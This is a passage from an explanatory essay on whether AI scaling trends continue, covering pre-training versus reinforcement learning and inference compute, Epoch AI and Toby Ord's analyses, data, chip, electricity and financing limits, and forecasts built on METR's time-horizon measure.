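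Defenders of scaling reply that OpenAI skipped the larger run for reasons unrelated to whether it would have worked. Chips were scarce, and the company also needed them to serve customers and test ideas. Releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require a company to expand its computing capacity tenfold every year, which Epoch AI's Josh You considers unrealistic. Post-training for reasoning also offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said that pre-training "isn't dead" but was on hold until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

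This explains OpenAI's decision well, but we don't know how good the larger model would have been, because nobody trained it. The explanation also implies that, for a while, a dollar spent on post-training improved ability more than a dollar spent on pre-training. Someone who predicted GPT-5's abilities from its training compute alone would have expected a weaker model than GPT-4.5.

Grok 4 is the reverse case, since Transformer reports that xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks xAI tried to "brute force" its way to a result. If weaker methods held Grok 4 back despite its extra compute, that would fit the OpenAI case, where better methods would have made up for less compute. But each case is a single model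 from a company that publishes little about its training, so this explanation is a guess.

OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply again in 2026, as expected if the pause had been temporary. But Pachocki credits both long-term research and investment in compute, which had again grown together.

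## Is it still the same curve after the turn to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning?

OpenAI's systems kept improving, largely because of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while the loss of its base models barely moved. Both methods use compute, so researchers have drawn scaling curves for them too. These curves differ from those of Kaplan and colleagues in their shapes and in the quantities on their axes.

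### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to problems whose answers a computer can check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. A model attempts each mathematics problem 16 times, writing up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning before each solution. A program then scores each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

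Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because any reasoning that tends to end in right answers becomes more common.

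If all 16 attempts fail, they don't differ in outcome, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16. The method therefore depends on a pre-trained model that already succeeds occasionally.

Inference compute grows with the length of the reasoning, so writing 10,000 tokens takes roughly a hundred times as much as writing 100. Developers can also run several attempts in parallel and combine the results.

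### Straight lines and levelling curves

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024 with two graphs of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. One plotted accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord works out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that both are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, more training raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues argued that inference compute, if used well, can help more than extra parameters.

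A straight line on such a graph means that each equal gain in accuracy takes ten times as much compute as the last. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that o1's reasoning and brute force look much the same on this graph. Suppose a program guesses blindly and a checker keeps any right answer. If the program's chance per guess is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from one in ten for the easiest problems to one in a million for the hardest, every tenfold increase in guesses solves about another fifth of the problems, which also produces a straight line. A model that must commit to one answer is doing more than this, but you can't tell that from the line.

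The line can't continue forever either. At 33 points for every hundredfold increase, o1's training line would pass 100% after roughly another hundredfold. Khatri and colleagues therefore fit a curve that levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model has made 10% of its gain at a third of M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M, so most of the gain comes within a tenfold increase in compute.

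Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters and measured its success on 1,000 held-out problems. In the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued to 100,000, and the results stayed close to the prediction. This is a real forecast, but it covers only a doubling of GPU-hours, and the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

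The ceiling depended on the model and the training method. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. A run that levels off therefore shows the limit of one model and one method, and a developer may be able to raise that limit by changing either.

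It is also hard to tell in advance whether a run will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both a straight line and a levelling curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. The runs then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off and fell further and further below it. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores well at twice the compute, but their forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable.

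Results from games show similar limits. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in two video games. The usual measure, average points per game, didn't extrapolate well. They instead compared every pair of agents by which scored more in the same game situations, and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held at up to a hundred times the compute of the smaller runs. On the usual Elo scale, an agent trained with ten times the compute of another would outscore it about four times in five. But in one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws need not exist for every environment.

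### Does this training add ability or draw it out?

Pachocki holds that later training only draws out abilities that pre-training created. If he is right, the pre-training loss curve still determines what a model can do, and reinforcement learning only makes it succeed more reliably. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

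Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Given 100 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After reinforcement learning, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 10% to 45%, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, even with 100 attempts at each.

Cheng and colleagues found this pattern on several mathematics tests with 1,024 attempts. They found the opposite on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved. One model's success rate per attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

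They also compared the strategies in the models' written reasoning. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that making rare strategies more common could explain even the gain on BoxNet.

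Chess allows a cleaner experiment because researchers can control all of a model's training data. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, showed them examples of written-out analysis, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, the pre-training loss predicted how well a model played after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

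This is the best evidence of continuity between the old curve and the new one, though it comes from small models and only two subjects. It suggests that the two kinds of training complement each other. For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Success within 16 attempts hardly improved in the larger chess models, but on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led to correct moves that had almost never appeared before, along with some wrong ones.

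Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a more favourable result for its own model. Success on the training problems rose steadily with reinforcement learning, whether the model had one attempt or 16, and accuracy also rose on tasks that Meta had kept out of training. Meta measures the training in steps and doesn't give the compute, so outsiders can't put this result on the same scale as the others.

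### The acceleration after reasoning models

The time trend might have stayed straight if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had merely replaced slowing pre-training. Epoch AI tested this in its April 2026 study with four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizons published by the testing organisation METR, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

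Epoch fitted eight candidate curves to each. The simplest was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third allowed one line to bend once. The other five steepened over time, from a slight logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date.

Epoch judged the candidate curves by how well they predicted later results. For the capabilities index, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on later ones. It then added one more result, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until it had used all the data. The main score was the average error over the following six months. Epoch also selected the data in four different ways, for example by using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

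On the first three measures, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, which showed no speed-up, a single straight line predicted best.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't identify the rate or the cause. Several of the steepening curves fit individual measures nearly as well as the two-line model, and one of these, a hyperbola, would mean that progress keeps accelerating rather than changing pace once. The two-line model also benefits from hindsight, since nobody could have drawn a line for reasoning models before they existed. Developers expanded reinforcement learning, increased inference compute and began having models write out their reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch can't separate the effects.

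Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to grade, because the three measures that showed a speedup focus heavily on programming and mathematics.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

In October 2025, Ord argued that the speed-up couldn't last. On o1's graphs, accuracy rises about half as fast with reinforcement-learning compute as with inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% on AIME would therefore take 100 times as much inference compute or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. A later OpenAI graph gave some support to this estimate, showing accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% between o1 and o3 as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

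To compare this with pre-training, Ord uses estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute is worth about as much as 100 times the training compute, roughly the step between early GPT generations. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as inference, which brings him to a factor of a million:

| What a developer scales | From 20% to 80% on AIME | One GPT-sized step |
|---|---|---|
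| Pre-training | no estimate | 100× |
| Inference | 100× | 1,000× |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

Early gains required little extra compute because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times pre-training compute. Once the two are equal, as xAI's launch chart suggested they were for Grok 4, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also predicted that the faster trend would fade in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

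Ord also attributes most of the benefit to longer reasoning. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* reports a comparison on hard mathematics problems in which reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points at a fixed length of reasoning. Letting the trained model reason about 30 times longer added another 28, or 82% of the total gain.

His large factors depend heavily on slopes read from a few unlabelled graphs. The two reinforcement-learning graphs have slopes of about 16 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 60 points would take roughly 4,000 to 7,000 times the compute, which he rounds to 10,000. At 20 points per tenfold increase, the factor would be 1,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a related objection, noting that the recipe of Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of an older method on comparable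 tests. If OpenAI doubled its slope too, the factor would fall from 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. Epoch thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient at the time of o1, when it was a small part of the budget.

In *How well does RL scale* (2025), a forum discussion of the essay, one participant objected that reinforcement learning raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. GPT-5 with a great deal of inference compute is much better than GPT-4 with the same amount, the participant argued, so the training isn't just an expensive substitute for thinking longer. Ord agreed that most of the benefit comes from making longer reasoning productive, but said that users must then pay for the longer reasoning every time. However, if neither the training nor the longer reasoning works well without the other, dividing the credit 18 to 82 understates the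 training's contribution, much as the order of changes altered the credit in Davidson's example.

Another participant, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, questioned his explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had pointed out that a model gets far less information from a right-or-wrong reward than from predicting every token. But if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute for the same progress, the line would move sideways and keep its slope. For the line to be shallower, the inefficiency has to grow during training.

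Longer reasoning could increase the compute that each training step takes. Suppose the length of each attempt increases in proportion to the number of training steps n. The total compute C is then proportional to n², so log n rises half as fast as log C. If ability rises with log n, it rises only half as fast with log C as it would with attempts of constant length. Ord accepted that this might explain part of the poor scaling. Controlling the length might therefore help. Meta says that a penalty on thinking time made Muse Spark solve some problems with far fewer tokens, after which it improved further by lengthening its answers again.

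Jacob guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much. Even by his guess, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps less than the same increase in pre-training.

### One trend or a change of axis?

People who see continuity usually mean that a succession of methods sustains the trend. Each method follows an S-shaped curve, and developers move to the next before the last has flattened completely. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* observes that "we've come up with a new thing twice now" and that we may do so again. Even without another new method, it projects that better algorithms will multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4. Together, they would multiply it by 4.2 each year, or by ten about every 1.6 years.

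The opposing view is that people changed the horizontal axis when results on the old curve disappointed. The early graphs had pre-training compute on that axis, and later ones had reinforcement-learning compute, inference compute or just the date. Ord wrote in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the most important trend in modern AI, the scaling-up of training compute, had come to an end. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* drew the stronger conclusion that neither pre-training nor reinforcement learning had much further to go.

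The sceptics are right that this isn't one scaling law, since a formula for loss doesn't describe a model that learns from rewards. Two successes are also weak evidence that a third will follow, especially as nobody has counted the promising methods that failed. But the claim that training compute had stopped mattering was premature. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026, and the chess experiments suggest that a lower loss also makes reinforcement learning more productive.

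Comparing successive models at the same amount of inference compute would give better evidence. If their scores stopped rising, longer reasoning would explain the remaining progress. Ord himself reads OpenAI's graphs as showing that o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, and o3 about three times as many to match GPT-5, so training was still improving scores when models used the same number of tokens.

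Those comparisons also need to account for the size of the task. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a model may use more tokens because it is doing a job that would take a person longer. If it uses ten times the compute for a job ten times as long, it is no less efficient. He proposes comparing models at the same fraction of the cost of paying a person to do the task. He suspects that most progress in 2025 would still show up in this comparison, but his graphs use invented data.

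Developers could also give a model from before reinforcement learning 100 times as much inference compute. If it caught up with the finished model, the training would mainly have reduced the inference compute needed for the same results. If its performance levelled off below the finished model's, the training would have extended what the model can do.

To support the larger claim of a single path, researchers would have to combine pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in one formula, fit it to existing models and predict how the next generation will perform. The case for continuity would be strong if the formula kept working without a new term for each new method. The predictions should include tasks judged by people, such as teaching or negotiation, because success in mathematics and programming alone could come from having a program to mark the answers.

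## What does each further gain cost, and can the inputs keep growing?

Each further gain tends to take several times as much compute as the last, whether developers scale up pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference. How far developers can follow these curves therefore depends on how much the next gain requires and whether anyone can supply the text, chips, electricity and money for it.

### The price of halving the excess

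With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the excess loss (the part above the irreducible loss) falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), where C is training compute. To halve the excess, a developer has to multiply compute by a factor m such that m^(−0.154) = 1/2, so

m = 2^(1/0.154) ≈ 2^6.5 ≈ 90.

Suppose a training run costs $1 million and the price of compute doesn't change. Halving the excess once would raise the cost to $90 million, halving it twice to $8.1 billion, and halving it three times to $729 billion.

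The refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* has a compute exponent of 0.178, which lowers the factor to 49 and the cost of three halvings to $118 billion. But it also has a higher floor, so there is less excess to halve, and a drop of a fixed size becomes more expensive. These are the increases in compute needed if a developer starts from Gopher's budget and always uses the best split:

| Improvement | Published constants | Refitted constants |
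|---|---|---|
| Halve the excess loss | 90× | 49× |
| Lower the loss by 0.05 | 4.6× | 8.6× |
| Lower the loss by 0.10 | 33× | 290× |

### Are these good returns?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that the scaling laws show "poor but predictable scaling". He points to Kaplan's graph, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. Kaplan's exponent is 0.050, or one twentieth, so halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, which is an increase of about a million times (2²⁰). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord says that developers have halved the loss once but would need another million times as much compute to halve it again.

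If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a problem practical if the power is above about three. Ord adds that better algorithms cut the compute required to about a third each year but don't change how steeply it grows with accuracy. The transformer is a partial exception, since its advantage over the LSTM increased with scale.

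Ord's million is much larger than 90 because he halves the whole loss. Under Chinchilla's formula, loss cannot fall below 1.69, so no amount of compute could halve a loss of 1.93. The size of the improvement also depends on whether it is measured in loss or perplexity, and neither measures what the improvement is worth to a buyer. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from about 403 to 20, so the same millionfold increase in compute improves loss twofold and perplexity twentyfold.

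Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than loss. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before it, and people found each step impressive. He thinks the scaling laws excited the leaders of AI companies because they had room to spend thousands of times more, and because a system that could replace half of human labour would earn back even that much. If income grows faster than spending on compute, each larger training run can be a better investment than the last.

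Anthropic's finances give this reply some support. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), while Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year. But revenue isn't profit, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that AI companies have to spend more on serving customers as they win more of them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd points out that Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI and can't keep gaining market share forever.

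### How much text is left?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the supply of public human writing. In their revised figures for 2024, the pages that search engines index hold about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think 10 to 40% of this is good enough for training, and that reading it several times is worth as much as having three to five times more text. Taking 20% and a factor of four,

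510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would grow fortyfold in a little over four years, reaching that size in 2028. The forecast's full range is 2026 to 2032.

Training a model on 400 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, over 80,000 times Chinchilla's compute. With either set of constants, this would remove more than 80% of Chinchilla's excess loss. Developers who train smaller models for longer would run out of text with much less compute. At a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio, which Patel and Han give as the upper end of current practice, they would use up the 400 trillion tokens at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern.

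The supply of training data won't keep up with compute by itself. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and that good code, mathematics and medical text are especially scarce.

Repeating training text helps up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that about four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on new text. Further passes brought useful gains up to about 16 and none after about 40. In their formula, repeated text can lose its value but can't make a model worse. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), too many passes did make models worse, because they began to overfit, fitting the training text so closely that they did worse on new text. The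 researchers used only 200 million tokens. Even when they tuned the number of passes for each model size, ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With the standard training method, then, extra compute can't fully make up for a shortage of text.

Models can also write training text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Used alone, web pages rephrased by another model did not significantly beat ordinary web pages. Mixing ordinary pages with any kind of synthetic text worked much better than using that kind alone, and for textbook-style text, a mix containing one third worked better than one containing two thirds. So synthetic text extends the supply of human text, at least for small models, but has not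 replaced it. Villalobos and colleagues also count images and video, which they estimate are equivalent to 300 trillion and 1,350 trillion tokens respectively, though it is uncertain how much these would teach a model about language. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the limit on human text, since a model can train on problems whose answers a program checks.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures the world's AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than a million. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025, so part of OpenAI's growth came from taking a larger share of that stock.

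A company can't do that indefinitely. Suppose the two companies together hold 20% of the world's compute, and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, reaching about 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the industry. Epoch calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. But it doesn't predict a sudden halt around 2029, because companies would still be adding chips and finding better methods.

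These figures cover all the chips a company uses, including those that serve customers. The training compute of closed models released in 2026 is not public, and Epoch has only limited data on closed models after early 2025. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the compute used in the largest training runs is still growing at the earlier rate of four to five times a year.

A shortage of electricity or building sites can delay a company that has money for chips. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier, and the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the additional capacity would cost about $380 billion at Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. The Information cites a higher estimate from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, up to $50 billion per gigawatt, and says such infrastructure can take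 years to finance and build. A site needs a large power connection, permits and equipment as well as land. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack are spreading 1.43 gigawatts over five sites, partly so that several developers can build at once.

There are already signs of a compute shortage. Todd reports that the price of rented compute, which had historically fallen by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months of 2026. Anthropic's customers ran into usage limits and outages that spring.

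### Who pays?

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. Epoch AI compared the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations. Spending was growing about 70% a year and cash about 23%, so spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026 if both trends continued. After that, the five together would have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. On these trends, Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash, and Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operations brought in 30% more.

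Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI expansion. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped in 2026. Investors lent $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that. The largest protected part pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which also ranks behind it for repayment, pays 8.5%. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information calls capital the main bottleneck.

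Epoch's case study is good evidence that a fast-growing company could borrow in early 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen in a downturn. Broadcom and Google, which backs the data centre leases, are insuring against the failure of an industry they sell to. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Anthropic's payments and its backers' AI income could fall at the same time.

Analysts expect spending to stop growing after 2027. The forecasts in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay roughly flat until 2030. These forecasts may again prove too low, because analysts raised their 2026 estimate from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July of that year.

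### Do running costs last?

Ord objects that users have to pay for longer reasoning every time. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this expense may not persist. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of tasks in general falls five- to tenfold per year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

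Epoch accepts that harder tasks often require longer outputs and that the first users pay high prices. It also says that distilled models seem brittle and may perform better on benchmarks than in practice, so its measurements could overstate the fall in cost.

The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress to higher scores had required more expensive models. Suppose the hardest task a model can do costs $100 this year and $20 next year. If next year's hardest task takes ten times as much computation as the old one, it will cost $200. If Epoch AI's rate holds, high running costs delay widespread use by a year or two. They could still restrict the newest abilities to those who can pay.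 Epoch also expects a shortage of compute to raise the price of using frontier models for long agent tasks.

### When an agent costs more than a person

METR (2026) proposes comparing the costs of AI and human work directly. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and people achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. For example, if people charge $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent achieves 1% for $1,000 but can't improve further, its horizon is $2,500, because people would also achieve 1% for that amount.

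METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest. Answers from two prolific contributors implied that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents that started from a record set in March 2026. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts the real gains at about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

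The way the agents levelled off is more informative than the dollar figures. METR suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so further runs bring little once it has found them. If so, a larger inference budget would reach diminishing returns much sooner than a larger human team. The result is provisional because the estimate of human costs is rough, and experiments took up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, which METR thinks a better set-up would reduce. METR also tested only agents working alone, and more capable models have since come out. If an agent's returns stopped falling faster than people's, the two curves might never cross, leaving no horizon. METR says that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

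### How the trend could end while the law holds

A scaling law relates loss to compute, but it doesn't account for the financing and planning permission needed to keep compute growing. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips grew from one unit to three in 2025, and spending then stayed at that year's level. If chips became 30% more cost-effective every year, as they have historically, and none wore out, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the next year, then 1.6-fold, then 1.5-fold, and the rate would eventually approach 1.3. The 90-fold increase in compute that halves the excess loss takes a little over three years at fourfold annual growth, but 17 years at 1.3-fold growth. New models would still fall on the same line when loss is plotted against compute, but loss would fall more slowly over time.

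Better algorithms would reduce the slowdown. If they kept multiplying effective compute by 3 each year, the wait would lengthen only from about 1.8 years to 3.3. But researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms, so algorithmic progress might slow too.

Political decisions could have the same effect. Governments could refuse permits or power connections, and developers could agree to the limits on perplexity that Pachocki proposes. Companies might then not be allowed to carry out a larger run, even if they were certain it would lower the loss.

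Advocates of scaling can answer that revenue from AI will fund further growth. Ord describes how each generation of models might earn enough to fund the next until the systems could improve themselves. That is possible, but anyone who extends fourfold growth in compute far into the 2030s is already assuming that AI will have transformed the economy by then, so the extended curve isn't independent evidence that it will.

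## How reliable are forecasts made by extending the curves?

Suppose the money, chips and text keep coming. A forecaster who wants a date for general capability still has to get from a line on a graph to a point on the calendar. She argues that some measure of AI has doubled at regular intervals for years, that it will go on doubling, and that AI will be generally capable once the measure reaches a certain value. The arithmetic is then short:

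waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present value).

The date is right only if three conditions hold:

1. The process that produced the trend stays the same.
2. The measure keeps its meaning as its value rises.
3. The threshold for general capability has a known place on the axis.

### From brains to task lengths

Early forecasters extended the trend of falling computing prices and used the human brain's estimated processing power as the threshold. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needed about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and he expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in *The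 Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020 and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

Moravec's hardware forecast was close. A gaming graphics card sold in 2022 performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations per second. But hardware alone doesn't produce a human-level mind, which also requires the right program.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, compared the brain with training runs instead. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second and a person learns for a billion seconds (about 32 years), a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Her highest estimate, for the computation in all of evolution, was 10⁴¹. If compute grew fivefold a year, training runs would take 24 years to get from the lifetime figure to the evolution figure, so the choice of threshold matters more than any detail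 of the trend. Cotra weighed several such comparisons and arrived at a median of about 2050 for AI that transforms the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She was right to give the lifetime figure little weight, since PaLM's training had passed it by 2022 without bringing about such a change. That year she moved her median to 2040.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about 3.2 times a year, so effective compute was growing tenfold a year. Adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents, he expected another jump of the same size by 2027 and called AGI by then "strikingly plausible". The inputs on his graph were measurable, but the school ages were an analogy,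 and it is unclear what an equal jump beyond a high-school student would mean.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's graph uses measured task times instead of the analogy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

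chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the agent has an 80% chance on a four-hour task, 94% on a one-hour task, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

A horizon of 16 hours refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,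 and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They wrote that if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

An exponential curve fitted METR's data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but it acknowledges that such a curve would look exponential at first.

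### When would an AI do a month's work?

Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). METR has published several doubling times, which vary with the years and tasks it included. A chart by Poleg, a writer on technology and work, shows two of METR's later fits.

| Doubling time | Period covered | Days from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | since 2024 | 301 |
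| 129 days | since 2023 (later fit) | 437 |
| 188 days | since 2019 (later fit) | 636 |
| 207 days | since 2019 (earlier fit) | 700 |

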